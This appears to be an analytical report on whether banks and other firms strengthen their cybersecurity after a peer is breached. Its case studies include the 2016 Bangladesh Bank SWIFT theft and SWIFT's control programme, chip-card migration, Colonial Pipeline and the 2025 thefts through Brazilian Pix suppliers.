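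Auditors could therefore carry lessons from a breached company to its peers. An auditor who has seen how intruders got past one client's login controls knows to test for the same weakness at other clients. *The economic cost of cybersecurity breaches* (Haislip, Kolev and colleagues, 2019) found that audit fees rose at a breached company's industry peers in the year of the breach. If auditors were charging for extra work, and not only for extra risk, they should have found more weaknesses. Ashraf found fewer, which makes it less likely that peers looked better only because nobody was checking.

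This route works through audits of public companies, so in finance it would miss unlisted institutions such as the credit unions that lost service after the attack on Ongoing Operations. Because the audits are annual, it is also too slow to stop attackers who are already scanning for the same flaw.

Companies also copy one another without being prompted by an auditor. Hajizada and colleagues cite a study of Finnish security managers who tended to follow others' choices of products. Copying a peer's purchases helps if the peer understood its own problem, but the peer may have bought the product for appearances, in which case copying spreads the mistake.

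### More cash and lower share prices

Other studies find that peers clearly react to a breach, but not in ways that make anyone's systems safer. Garg (2020), in *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings*, used breaches from 2005 to 2017 and found that victims raised their cash from 23% of assets to 26.87%. Cash holdings also rose at companies in the same industry, companies headquartered within 100 miles of the victim, and suppliers whose major customer had been breached.

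Extra cash can pay for a recovery, but it does not make a company harder to break into. When the breach occurred at an unlisted subsidiary, the parent company's peers increased their cash but the parent did not. This is odd if the peers were learning from the breach, because the parent should have had at least as much reason to act. Companies were accumulating cash over this period anyway, and some of that trend may remain in the estimates for peers.

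Studies of share prices conflict on how investors expect a breach to affect other companies. Investors might sell a peer's shares because they think it has the same weakness, or buy them because they expect it to win the victim's customers. Haislip and colleagues studied 353 breaches between 2010 and early 2018 and found that peers lost an average of 0.13% of their value over three days. That is about $4.5 million for an average peer worth $3.35 billion, or roughly $148 million per breach across 33 peers. By contrast, Jeong, Lee and Lim studied 84 breach announcements from 2010 to 2016 and found that competitors benefited.

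Even if the losses are the better estimate, they don't show whether peers strengthened their defences. Investors may have valued the shares lower because they expected the next attack to succeed, or because they expected the company to spend heavily on preventing it. A loss of $4.5 million is also a weak incentive for a company of that size, and many security programmes would cost more.

*From Shares to Shields* studied companies with employee share-ownership plans and found that after the first noticeable breach in an industry, peers increased the number of employees who owned shares by 7 to 10%. The reason may be that staff who own part of the company take more care with its data, and the study also found that the way shares are distributed among employees is related to the risk of a breach. This is closer to hardening than holding more cash is, since attackers often get in through careless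 employees. But it is still an indirect measure, and wider share ownership does not patch vulnerable systems such as NetScaler.

### What would settle the question for banks

Ashraf's and Liu's studies deserve more weight on whether peers harden than the studies of cash and share prices, because Ashraf measures controls inside companies that escaped a breach and Liu measures whether breaches became rarer. Together they make it likely that some peers learn something. Neither shows that most companies in a sector improved, that the weakest did, or that any of them acted within weeks. Core coverage stayed flat in Hajizada and colleagues' comparison group, which suggests the average response is small, though that study was not designed to measure it.

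None of these studies isolates banks. Hajizada and colleagues matched organisations by industry but then pooled the results. In Mutallimov and colleagues' sample, 44 of the 338 incidents were in finance, insurance and real estate, but the main estimates separate attacks by type, not industry. *From Shares to Shields* repeats its analysis without financial companies, which shows that they do not drive the result but does not measure how they respond. Banks could respond more than other companies because supervisors press them to, or less because they already have the products that a manufacturer buys only after an attack.

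Some of the evidence is anecdotal. Garg recounts that after the Equifax breach, the head of FICO, which produces credit scores, said the company had hired a new chief information officer and increased its spending on security. A company that learned from a peer's breach would do this, but FICO is only one company, in almost the same business as Equifax, and the account comes from its own chief executive.

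The attack on ICBC in November 2023 would make a good test. Researchers could compare how long each bank took to fix new flaws in the year before the attack and the year after, and do the same for companies outside finance of similar size that used the same products. If the banks became 20 days faster and the other companies 5, researchers would attribute the 15-day difference to the attack. Several months of data from before the attack would show whether the banks were already improving faster than the other companies.

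The other companies would also have read about ICBC, so the test would probably understate the effect. Researchers could also compare banks that had the Citrix gateway with banks that used another maker's. If only the Citrix users improved, banks had learned about one product, but if both groups did, they had learned something broader about leaving gateways unpatched. Researchers would also need to report the slowest tenth of banks separately and count later break-ins by any method.

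Much of the necessary data probably exists. Security companies such as Tenable calculate patching times by industry, and supervisors can ask banks for records that outsiders never see. Until someone combines these sources, the best evidence on banks comes from individual attacks and the rules that followed them, such as the security controls that the payment-messaging network SWIFT imposed on its users after the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank.

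## Did banks harden after the Bangladesh Bank theft?

In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and sent false payment orders for about $951 million. They stole $81 million. The orders went over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. SWIFT responded with security rules for all its users, more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries. The case is unusually informative because the rules applied to all of Bangladesh Bank's peers, and SWIFT and its overseers have published figures on how many complied.

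### How the thieves sent the money

SWIFT is a bank-owned cooperative that carries messages between banks but doesn't move money. A bank that wants to pay someone in dollars usually keeps a dollar account at a larger bank in the United States, called its correspondent. It sends the correspondent a SWIFT message giving the amount and the recipient, and the correspondent takes the money from the account and passes it on. The network confirms that the message came from the sending bank's system, but it has no way to check whether an employee or an intruder typed it.

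Bangladesh Bank kept part of the country's foreign reserves at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. According to *SWIFT's Customer Security Program* (Dhavase, 2022), the break-in began with an email from an invented job applicant. An employee downloaded the applicant's CV, which contained malware, and the attackers spent nearly a year inside the network collecting passwords and learning how the bank made payments. IBTimes UK's *Swift says more cyber thefts took place post Bangladesh Bank heist* reports that the bank lacked even a basic firewall and had connected its payment computers with second-hand switches.

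On the evening of Thursday 4 February, the thieves sent the New York Fed 35 payment orders. Offices in Bangladesh close on Fridays, New York's weekend came next, and the following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines, where most of the money was going. The thieves had also tampered with the software that recorded payments and the printer that produced confirmations, so staff in Dhaka could not check in the usual ways what had left the account.

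The New York Fed carried out five of the orders, worth $101 million, and held the other thirty. Luck played a large part in stopping the thirty, because the address of the receiving branch in Manila contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions, and the match prompted a closer look. A bank in Sri Lanka returned $20 million, according to The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025). The other $81 million went to four accounts at the Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation in the Philippines and from there into casinos. In August 2026 The Daily Observer reported that Bangladesh had recovered $15 million of the $81 million and that the police had still not filed their report. Investigators believe the thieves belonged to a North Korean state-backed group, according to OCCRP's *Bangladesh* (2023).

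### Earlier thefts that few people heard about

Thieves had used the same method at least a year before the Bangladesh Bank theft. On 12 January 2015, the US bank Wells Fargo received a message from a SWIFT terminal at Banco del Austro in Ecuador requesting a transfer to Hong Kong. Fortune's *Cyber Thieves Are Exploiting the Backbone of Global Banking* (2016), a Reuters investigation, found that Wells Fargo made at least 12 such transfers over ten days, totalling $12 million. Banco del Austro later sued, arguing that the US bank should have noticed that the payments were suspicious (The Japan Times, 2016).

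Both banks and a New York court therefore knew about the theft, but according to SecurityWeek, SWIFT first heard of it in May 2016 from Reuters, whose reporters had found the court papers. That was 16 months after the theft, and Bangladesh Bank had already lost its money.

In late 2015 Tien Phong Bank in Vietnam spotted false SWIFT orders for a little over €1 million and stopped them by contacting the other parties. The public learned of the attempt only in May 2016, when the bank confirmed it. Bangladesh had also had an earlier case, the 2013 theft of $250,000 from Sonali Bank, a state-owned commercial bank in Dhaka (Fortune, 2016).

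If Banco del Austro or Wells Fargo had told SWIFT at once, other banks could have had almost 13 months' warning before the Bangladesh Bank theft in February 2016. A warning might not have protected Bangladesh Bank, which had no firewall, but it would have given correspondent banks, including the New York Fed, a reason to question large, unusual orders even when they came with valid credentials.

### SWIFT's response

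On 24 May 2016, less than four months after the theft, SWIFT's chief executive, Gottfried Leibbrandt, announced a Customer Security Programme. In his speech (SWIFT 2016), he called the theft a watershed and said SWIFT knew of at least two similar cases. The programme had five parts: SWIFT would share more information about attacks, tighten security requirements for the software its customers ran, write guidelines and audit frameworks for them, help them spot unusual payments, and certify outside suppliers. Leibbrandt stressed that the thieves had broken into customers' systems, not SWIFT's network, and that SWIFT was "not a regulator".

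In late August SWIFT wrote to its customers again. Attackers had targeted more banks since June, and some of the banks had lost money, according to IBTimes UK's account of the letter. SWIFT told customers to install the latest version of its software by 19 November. It warned that it might report those who didn't to regulators and other banks (Paganini, 2016, *SWIFT discloses more cyber attacks on its bank members*).

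That September, Leibbrandt described three more attacks, all of which had failed. According to CIO, a correspondent bank became suspicious of one bank's payments and discovered that intruders had altered that bank's payment reports, as had happened in Bangladesh. It then found that the account due to receive the money also appeared in the payments of a second bank, which had intruders too. The bank that held the receiving account had already raised the alarm because it suspected money laundering. The third target had up-to-date antivirus software and SWIFT's latest security patch, and alerts from both stopped the fraud. At least one other bank had therefore hardened enough within about seven months to defeat an attack.

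Most banks had not moved so quickly. CIO reports that banks had been slow to make the changes SWIFT recommended, even though their own money was at risk, and that SWIFT had decided to make many of the changes compulsory. The theft and the copycat attacks that followed had not been enough to make banks harden voluntarily. The attacks continued, and in December 2016 a SWIFT executive would say only that there had been "a meaningful number of cases", according to Fortune.

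SWIFT published its rules in the spring of 2017, with 16 mandatory controls and 11 advisory ones. The mandatory controls included separating the computers used for SWIFT from the rest of the bank's network and requiring more than a password to log in. Customers were originally due to certify their own compliance by July 2017, CIO reported, but the deadline became 31 December. SWIFT announced that 89% of customers, accounting for over 99% of the messages on its main service, had submitted an attestation by that date. SWIFT has since made more of the controls mandatory. By 2025 there were 25 mandatory and 7 advisory controls, according to BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2025*.

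### What the attestations are worth

The 89% figure is the share of customers that stated how far they complied, not the share that were secure. In that first round, a bank that admitted failing half the controls counted the same as one that met them all. SWIFT did not ask for full compliance until the end of 2018.

Until 2020, SWIFT let banks assess their own compliance, and the banks with the least security expertise were the least able to do this accurately. Banks also had a motive to rate themselves generously, because other banks could see the result. Suppose that 70 out of 100 banks meet every control and report this, and that 15 of the other 30 also report full compliance. The attestations would show 85% compliance, but 15 of those 85 banks would have a weakness they had not reported.

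SWIFT has required an independent assessment since 2021. The assessor can be an outside firm or a separate department of the same bank, such as internal audit, and about half of the banks use their own staff. The requirement is an improvement, though an internal auditor may find it hard to fail a colleague's work. The National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024) reports that the quality of assessors was inconsistent, one of the problems that led SWIFT to start certifying them in 2023.

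The National Bank of Belgium leads the group of central banks that oversees SWIFT, so its reports are the best outside source on the programme, although SWIFT supplies the data. The table combines SWIFT's figures for 2017 with figures from the 2024 report and the National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2023).

| End of year | Customers with a valid attestation | Attesting customers that reported full compliance | Users with an independent assessor |
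|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 89% | Not yet required | Not yet required |
| 2022 | 87% | 79% | 96% |
| 2023 | 86% | 84% | 93% |

Multiplying the first two percentages gives the share of all customers that reported full compliance, about 69% in 2022 and 72% in 2023. The 2024 report doesn't make clear whether its 84% refers to all customers or only to those that attested, but it describes compliance as in line with earlier years, which fits the second reading better. If so, more than a quarter of SWIFT's customers had not reported meeting the basic controls almost eight years after the theft.

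Dhavase gives different figures, reporting that 77% of users submitted in the first round and 96% had done so by July 2020. The 96% is hard to reconcile with the central bank's statement that the 2022 figure of 87% was similar to those of the two previous years. In both sets of figures, most users submitted early, but a minority was still not submitting years later.

SWIFT often emphasises traffic instead. Customers with independently assessed attestations send about 99% of messages, but a handful of giant banks account for much of that traffic. SWIFT's *Three years on from Bangladesh* (2019) examined attacks over the previous 15 months and found that every target was a smaller bank, judged by its daily number of cross-border payments. Most were in countries with a high risk of corruption and money laundering. At the end of 2023, the 14% of customers without a valid attestation were roughly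 1,650 institutions. They send very little of the traffic, but some are probably the kind of bank the thieves targeted.

### Pressure from other banks

SWIFT does not disconnect a bank that reports failing to meet the controls, but it informs the bank's supervisor and other banks can see the bank's status, according to BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026*. BDO is an accounting firm that sells assessments of compliance with the controls, so it has little reason to make the rules sound lenient.

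Other banks' opinions matter because a small bank can't make international payments without correspondents. A correspondent in New York that sees a poor attestation can phone to confirm large payments, set a lower limit, or close the account. *The cyberthreat facing the financial services industry* (Antonacci, 2018) compares this to how banks already adjust their dealings to a partner's credit risk. Antonacci, who directed the programme at SWIFT, expected this transparency to prompt more change than any other part of the programme. It gives a bank a business reason to improve weak security, even if its own managers think a theft unlikely.

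The arrangement depends on correspondents checking the attestations and acting on them. The overseers track how often banks consult each other's data but don't include the number in their reports. Correspondents also have commercial reasons to keep a paying customer. If losing business is the main penalty, a bank may overstate its compliance, which makes the independent assessments more important.

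The National Bank of Belgium wrote in both 2023 and 2024 that supervisors were using SWIFT's attestation data less than expected. This was partly because some countries have several supervisory authorities, and SWIFT struggled to identify and sign up the right ones. Attestation rates have been roughly flat since 2020, so any pressure from correspondents and supervisors seems to have had most of its effect on participation in the first few years.

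### Thefts after the rules

Thieves continued to steal through SWIFT while banks were putting the controls in place. The best-known cases are in the table.

| Bank and date | Amount | Recovered | Weakness used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far Eastern International Bank, Taiwan, October 2017 | About $60 million | All but about $500,000 | Malicious software spread through the bank's network to the computers that handled SWIFT payments |
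| Banco de Chile, May 2018 | About $10 million | No recovery announced at first | Intruders disabled thousands of computers, which distracted staff while false orders went out |
| Cosmos Bank, India, August 2018 | About $13.5 million, some $2 million of it through SWIFT | Part of the SWIFT money, from Hong Kong | Intruders replaced the system that approved card withdrawals and also reached the SWIFT system |
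| Bank of Valletta, Malta, February 2019 | €13 million | Reportedly about €10 million | Intruders reached the payment system, apparently after sending staff deceptive emails |

*Risk.net*'s *Swift user break-ins a 'repeat business' for hackers* counted at least eight cases in three years in which criminals took over the payment system of a smaller bank in an emerging country and sent false orders through banks in richer countries. With that many cases, the Bangladesh Bank theft cannot have closed off the method.

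Three of the four thefts happened before banks had to comply fully with the controls, so these cases are weaker evidence against the controls themselves. The Far Eastern theft came before the first attestation deadline. Banco de Chile and Cosmos were robbed in the year when banks had to attest but did not yet have to comply. The Bank of Valletta theft came six weeks after the deadline for full compliance. Attestations are not public, so outsiders can't check whether any of the four banks had claimed to meet a control that would have stopped the thieves.

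Cosmos also illustrates displacement within a single attack. The thieves used cloned cards to take most of the money from cash machines in more than two dozen countries, and took only about 15% of it through SWIFT. Even if every SWIFT control at Cosmos had worked, the bank would still have lost over $11 million.

Later victims often recovered a larger share of the stolen money than Bangladesh Bank did after the 2016 theft. Bangladesh has recovered less than a fifth of the $81 million that reached Manila, while Far Eastern recovered more than 99% of its losses and Bank of Valletta roughly three quarters. Staff at Bank of Valletta noticed that payments did not match the bank's records, and that same day they shut down its systems and asked other banks to stop the transfers. SWIFT had been urging its customers to check payments against an independent record, among other things. Banks had become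 better at limiting losses once intruders got in, which is a form of hardening. But four cases are too few to establish a trend, and these became famous partly for reasons unrelated to how much the bank recovered.

### Better defences or more careful thieves?

In April 2019 SWIFT reported that thieves had typically tried to send $10 million or more at a time until early 2018, but that the average fraudulent payment since then had been between $250,000 and $2 million. In its press release, SWIFT (2019) presented the report's findings as evidence that its security efforts were "paying off". But in the report, SWIFT supposed that the thieves had reduced the amounts to avoid detection, so the smaller payments might only mean that thieves had become harder to catch.

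The two explanations are compatible. Thieves have no reason to send $1 million instead of $20 million if the larger payment will go through, so the change suggests that banks had become better at stopping large payments. But the total stolen also depends on the number of payments. SWIFT found that recent incidents involved about ten fraudulent payments each, usually within two hours. Ten payments of $250,000 to $2 million total $2.5 million to $20 million, and the upper end is more than thieves took from Banco del Austro in 2015.

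The Banco del Austro theft also casts doubt on how new the smaller payments were. Its $12 million was sent in at least 12 transfers, averaging no more than $1 million each. The average order in the Bangladesh theft was about $27 million, but the target was a central bank with a very large account in New York. A small commercial bank may not have $27 million in its correspondent account. Some of the fall in payment size could therefore reflect displacement to smaller targets rather than better detection.

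Some of SWIFT's other findings suggest that defences had improved. Investigators identified most of the targeted banks before the thieves had sent any payments, and other banks in the chain stopped many of the payments that did go out. But thieves were also adapting. They had begun sending payment orders during working hours to blend in with normal traffic, and their accomplices withdrew the money within hours, whereas the Bangladesh thieves had waited for days.

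Deciding between the explanations would require the number of attempts each year and the share that succeeded, and SWIFT's report contains neither. The high proportion of attacks caught early is also a little misleading, because in 2018 SWIFT began working more closely with antivirus companies, which told it about intrusions at an early stage. It would have heard about more foiled attacks even if banks had been no better at foiling them. Dhavase writes that the amount of money at risk in attacks fell by two-thirds after the programme began, but this figure also comes from SWIFT.

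Later results are stronger evidence that banks hardened. The National Bank of Belgium reported that 2021 and 2022 were the first years since the programme began in which nobody sent a fraudulent message over the network, and its 2024 report said customers had still not reported one. Careful thieves could not as easily explain a fall from several thefts a year to none, since a bank would normally discover even a small theft when it checked its accounts.

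It is less clear which change caused the fall. Compulsory independent assessments began in mid-2021, so they can't explain why the clean record started that January. About three in ten SWIFT customers did not report full compliance in 2022, so not every bank had hardened. SWIFT sells a service that screens a bank's outgoing payments for unusual ones, which could protect even a bank with weak controls. But the service is optional, and SWIFT's *Annual review 2024* says the service gained more than 1,000 customers after December 2024, so many institutions didn't use it in the years when the fraud had apparently stopped. The thieves may also have moved to easier targets, as North Korean groups were by then stealing large sums in cryptocurrency.

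The count depends on what customers tell SWIFT, and banks don't always report thefts, as the Banco del Austro case showed. They are more likely to now, because the programme obliges them to share information about breaches. The count also covers only one kind of theft. If an intruder changes the recipient of a genuine payment before it reaches the SWIFT computers, the message that goes out may look ordinary. This could happen in banks' internal payment systems, which the controls have mostly not covered. According to BDO, the 2026 rules require banks to protect new connections between those systems and SWIFT, and SWIFT expects to extend the requirement to older connections in 2028.

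### Was the response fast?

The response was too slow to stop thieves from reusing the method. SWIFT announced its programme within four months of the theft, and some correspondent banks and software updates were stopping attacks by summer 2016. But thieves had robbed more banks by that August. The first compulsory step, attestation, came almost 23 months after the theft, and full compliance became mandatory after nearly 35. All but one of the later thefts in the table happened within those 35 months.

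The timetable was slow partly because SWIFT had to write rules that both small banks in poor countries and global banks could follow. It held more than 200 workshops on the controls, with over 14,500 participants, according to Antonacci. Customers still get up to 18 months to comply after SWIFT publishes a new version of the controls, so that they can budget for the work. That schedule is reasonable for rebuilding a network but too slow to counter thieves who can change the size and timing of their payments from one month to the next.

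The response did better on breadth. SWIFT could reach almost every bank that used the network, and the record strongly suggests that the slower banks acted more because of its rules than because of the news of the theft. The theft almost certainly led to the programme. Leibbrandt and the National Bank of Belgium both link the two directly, and SWIFT had previously left security on customers' premises largely to the customers.

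The central banks that oversee SWIFT had little legal power over it throughout this period. Versluys (2025), an article by National Bank of Belgium staff, describes the oversight as resting on "moral suasion", or persuasion without enforceable rules. Belgium passed a law in April 2025 that gives the overseers enforceable powers from early 2026. The article attributes the law to new technology, competition and geopolitics and does not mention the theft, so the law should not be counted as a late response to it. The law also applies only to SWIFT, not to the banks that use it. A bank that fails the controls still answers to its own national supervisor, which may not look at the data.

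## Which other attacks changed a whole sector, and how long did it take?

SWIFT could write rules for every bank on its network, but it still took almost three years to make full compliance compulsory. Responses to other large attacks have taken from a week to several years. Four useful comparisons are the floods of traffic against US bank websites, card thefts from US shops, the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, and thefts through the companies that connect Brazilian banks to the country's payment system. In a fifth case, US banks began to protect copies of their account data after an attack on a film studio.

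### Floods of traffic against US banks, 2012–2013

In a denial-of-service attack, attackers use thousands of computers they control to send a website more traffic than it can handle. A bank's customers can't log in, but nobody breaks into its systems or steals money.

In 2016 the US government charged seven Iranians over a campaign of this kind. According to Help Net Security's *7 Iranians indicted for cyber attacks on US banks and a dam*, the attacks began around December 2011 and became almost weekly in September 2012. They came between Tuesday and Thursday, during business hours, on more than 176 days. The campaign affected at least 46 financial institutions and companies, according to Fortune (2016). Trend Micro's *Seven Iranian Hackers Indicted over Alleged Cyber Attacks Targeting US Banks* reports that the heaviest floods reached 140 gigabits per second, far more than an ordinary bank's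 connection could carry.

US banks could already warn one another through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which they had set up in 1999. It raised its alert level that September, and members shared the addresses of the machines sending the traffic. Banks also bought capacity from companies that filter out malicious traffic before it reaches a website. Regulators did not order any of this, and they did not jointly tell banks to plan for such attacks until April 2014, about 18 months after the weekly attacks began and after the campaign had ended.

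Banks had good reasons to hurry. Each outage hurt the bank whose site was down, and a bank could buy filtering without rebuilding its internal systems. The attackers also struck repeatedly and sometimes named their targets in advance, so banks that had escaped one week could expect an attack the next. The banks' costs were modest, at tens of millions of dollars in total according to the indictment. Even $90 million would average less than $2 million for each of the 46 victims.

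No one has published a count of how many banks bought protection or when, so the speed of the response has to be inferred from accounts of the time. The attacks faded in mid-2013, but better defences may not be the reason. US officials believed that the attackers worked for the Iranian government, and in June 2013 Iran elected a president who favoured negotiating with the West. The new defences were also narrow. Extra capacity for web traffic would not have kept out the intruders who copied the contact details of 76 million households from JPMorgan Chase in 2014.

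### Card thefts and the move to chip cards

In 2013, most US payment cards stored their data only on a magnetic stripe, which gives a shop's terminal the same information at every purchase. A thief who copies that information can write it onto a blank card and use it to buy things. A chip generates a new code for each payment, so copied data is not enough to make a working chip card. Other rich countries had switched to chips years earlier. Central Banking's *US card fraud higher than in countries with chip technology* reports the Federal Reserve's finding that in 2015 counterfeit card fraud was "substantially greater" in the United States than in countries where chips were more common.

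The US plan to switch to chip cards came before the thefts that made it well known. In August 2011 Visa announced that it would change who paid for counterfeit fraud, starting in October 2015, and the other card networks followed. Until the change, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. Afterwards, a shop with no chip terminal would bear it if someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card there. The old arrangement gave shops little reason to buy new terminals, because most of the savings would have gone to the banks.

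In late 2013 thieves copied about 40 million card numbers from the tills of Target, one of the largest US retailers. They got into its network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, then installed a program that read card details from the tills' memory. Target disclosed the theft on 19 December. In April 2014, thieves entered the network of the home-improvement chain Home Depot with a password stolen from another supplier and used a similar program. By September they had stolen 56 million card numbers.

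Home Depot is an unusually clear example of a peer that started to harden within weeks of the news but was still too late. In January 2014 it began a project to encrypt card data at its tills, but it finished only in September, when the thieves had been inside its systems for about five months.

The thefts sped up some moves to chip cards. Target said it would spend $100 million to switch in early 2015, more than six months ahead of schedule, and President Obama ordered federal agencies to adopt the cards. But the card networks kept their October 2015 date, more than 21 months after Target's disclosure, and later gave gas stations until 2021 to convert their pumps.

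Chip payments grew quickly once the liability moved. According to the Federal Reserve (2018), their share of the value of in-person card payments rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. Losses from counterfeit cards fell only 13%, from $3 billion to $2.6 billion, but roughly three-quarters of in-person card spending still didn't use the chip.

Thieves also turned to payments that don't require presenting a card. In the Federal Reserve (2018) survey of card networks, in-person fraud fell from about 12 cents per $100 spent to 9 cents, while fraud on remote payments, such as those made online, rose from 15 cents to 19. More online shopping would not by itself explain the rise, because these rates already account for the amount spent. The shift was only partial, since the overall rate of card fraud by value fell slightly in the same year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments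 Fraud from 2012 to 2016*.

Results over a longer period are less encouraging. In *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, Hayashi (2025) examined debit cards on the networks that authorise and settle a payment in two separate messages. For these payments, the rate of counterfeit fraud has not declined, and fraud with lost or stolen cards has increased. Banks that issue the cards lose less than before, while shops and cardholders lose more. The change in liability clearly moved losses from banks to shops, but it is much harder to show that it reduced total losses for this large group of payments.

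Chips made one kind of stolen data less valuable but did nothing to secure a retailer's network. A thief could still get in with a contractor's password and steal the retailer's other data.

### Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021 ransomware hit the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The intruders got in with the password to an old remote-access account that had no second login step. Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million and shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution, while drivers queued for petrol.

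The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, already had the power to regulate before the attack but relied on companies to follow its guidelines voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). It issued its first compulsory directive on 27 May, 20 days after the attack. Companies that ran the most important pipelines had to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents to CISA, and report any gaps between their practices and TSA's guidelines. By late July every company covered had responded, TSA's head told a Senate committee (FCW's *TSA ramps up fuel pipeline cyber strategy* (2021)).

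A second directive that July was harder to meet than the requirement to name a coordinator. According to GAO (2021), the auditing office of the US Congress, it required protective measures, a plan for responding to incidents and a yearly review of how each company had designed its defences. GAO thought the directives important because TSA's voluntary guidelines had left out key protections. A company could have followed those guidelines fully and still had serious gaps.

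TSA could move this fast because the law lets it issue emergency directives without the usual public consultation. A government board has to approve them, and it ratified the second on 17 August, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021). Skipping consultation led to complaints from companies that parts of the directive did not suit the equipment that runs pipelines, and in 2022 TSA replaced many of the detailed instructions with goals that companies could meet in their own way.

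In 2023 the inspector general of TSA's parent department reported that TSA had not properly checked whether companies were complying. TSA had not followed up on companies' assessments of their own security, and it had neither standard procedures nor a formal system for tracking how they carried out the directives, according to HSToday. The perfect response rate of July 2021, like SWIFT's early attestation figures, therefore measures only whether companies sent something in.

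ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog* reports that TSA had not carried out four of GAO's six recommendations six years after GAO began making them. GAO had also found that TSA's directives, which a ransomware attack had prompted, did not match leading practices against ransomware.

The same series of emergency measures is still in use, according to a filing by TSA (2026). The oversight board approved renewed versions in June and August 2024 (DHS, 2025). Companies now have to send TSA a plan for testing their defences and a yearly report on the results, which should make compliance easier to check. TSA proposed permanent rules in November 2024, three and a half years after the attack.

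The group behind the attack announced within days that it was closing, and US authorities recovered about half of the ransom. But other ransomware groups continued: one stopped production at the meat company JBS before the end of May, and in July attackers hit hundreds of businesses through the software company Kaseya. No published data show whether attempts against pipelines became rarer or less successful.

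### Thefts through Brazilian payment suppliers

Pix is an instant payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in 2020. About 148 million people used it in December 2025. Institutions settle each payment with one another from reserves they hold at the central bank. Many smaller banks and payment companies connect to Pix through a technology supplier, which can send instructions on their behalf.

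One of these suppliers was C&M Software. On 30 June 2025, thieves used the company's access to take money from the reserve accounts of at least six institutions, according to LACNIC (2025), the internet registry for Latin America. Police arrested a C&M employee who they said had sold his login for about R$15,000, or under $3,000. Early estimates of the loss ran from R$400 million to R$3 billion, and the central bank's preliminary figure was R$800 million, about $150 million.

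Two months after the C&M attack, thieves struck another supplier, Sinqia, whose Pix connection served 24 banks. They took about $130 million using valid credentials belonging to a technology supplier, according to Vixio's *Brazil's New Payment Rules Raise Compliance Stakes For Banks And Fintechs*. The C&M attack had given such suppliers, and every institution that used one, reason to worry, but the same method still worked at the end of August.

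The central bank acted on 5 September, 67 days after the first theft and a week after the second. Its main measure, which took effect immediately, was a limit of R$15,000 per transfer for institutions that connect through a supplier and for payment companies without a central bank licence. Governor Gabriel Galípolo said that 99% of corporate transfers were below the limit (Ayres, *Brazil's central bank enhances security of the financial system*, Reuters). Stealing R$800 million under this limit would take more than 53,000 transfers, which gives a bank many more chances to notice.

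Institutions did not have to install anything for the limit to work, because the central settlement system automatically rejects larger Pix payments, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025). Demarest, a Brazilian law firm, says an institution can avoid the limit by using a supplier accredited by the central bank and providing an assurance report on its own security. This puts commercial pressure on suppliers to get accredited, because their customers cannot make large payments until they do.

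Other parts of the package took longer. The central bank had decided in November 2024, before the thefts, that only licensed institutions could take part in Pix. It now brought the application deadline forward from 31 December 2026 to 1 May 2026. It also ruled that, from March 2026, small institutions and cooperatives could no longer vouch for unlicensed payment companies in Pix. By December 2025, three months before that rule took effect, 39 of those companies (56%) had an acceptable sponsor and 31 still needed to change theirs, according to Banco Central do Brasil (2025). Institutions that disobeyed the central bank's orders on Pix could now be fined daily for up to 60 days, to a maximum total of R$12 million for the largest.

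Suppliers had four months to meet the new accreditation rules, but in early 2026 the central bank extended this to eight (SB24Horas). In the same week, thieves took money from a pooled account at Banco do Nordeste, a state-controlled bank, which then suspended Pix (SB24Horas). On 22 March, thieves took about $18 million from the reserves that BTG Pactual, one of Brazil's largest banks, held at the central bank for settling instant payments (The Paypers, *BTG Pactual suspends Pix following USD 18 million hacking attack*, 2026). Banco Rendimento suffered an intrusion in April and did not disclose any losses (The Rio Times, 2026).

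The September rules focused on suppliers and the institutions that used them. Banco Central do Brasil (2025) later acknowledged that institutions with their own connection faced lighter requirements, and proposed extending the stricter ones to them. The resulting rules require yearly penetration tests by independent specialists and forbid institutions from letting outsiders use the private keys that authorise their payments.

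It is hard to judge whether all this has made the sector safer. Banco Central do Brasil reported 76 significant incidents in 2025, 29% more than in 2024, and the number involving fraud rose from nine to 39. About 65% of the incidents came in the second half of the year, but that includes July and August, before the new rules. Institutions may also have reported more because the central bank was asking more questions.

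The known losses give some reason for optimism. *Brazil May Cut Off Pix Access for Cyber-Weak Banks* (Martinez, 2026) puts losses from the past year's attacks at R$1.5 billion. The C&M and Sinqia thefts would account for nearly all of that, so later thefts were probably much smaller, although some victims have not said how much they lost. The limit on transfers may partly explain the smaller thefts. By July 2026 the central bank was considering restricting access to Pix for institutions with weak security. That August, its financial stability committee was still discussing new cyber incidents and related frauds. In the cases the committee examined, thieves mostly moved the money out through cryptocurrency (Banco Central do Brasil's *66ª Ata do Comitê de Estabilidade Financeira* (2026)).

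### Sheltered Harbor

In November 2014 attackers whom the US government linked to North Korea destroyed data on thousands of computers at Sony Pictures. The studio could do without its systems for a while, but a bank that loses its records can't tell customers how much money they have. According to ThinkAdvisor (2018), bankers rehearsing cyberattacks realised that such an attack on even a fairly small firm could frighten other banks' customers into withdrawing their money.

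They responded by setting up Sheltered Harbor, an industry standard for protecting and restoring account data. Each night a participating bank encrypts a copy of its essential account records and stores it apart from its own network. It also arranges for another institution or a service provider to help restore service if its own systems and backups fail. This counts as hardening even though it does not keep intruders out.

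FS-ISAC, which had shared warnings during the traffic floods, announced the scheme in late 2016, two years after the attack on Sony. By March 2017 the scheme's members held roughly 60% of US retail banking and brokerage accounts, and the aim was for most members to be using the system by the end of the year (ABA Banking Journal (2017)). In June 2025 Sheltered Harbor (2025) reported more than 150 participants with about 72% of US deposit accounts. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the first includes members that had not yet started using the system.

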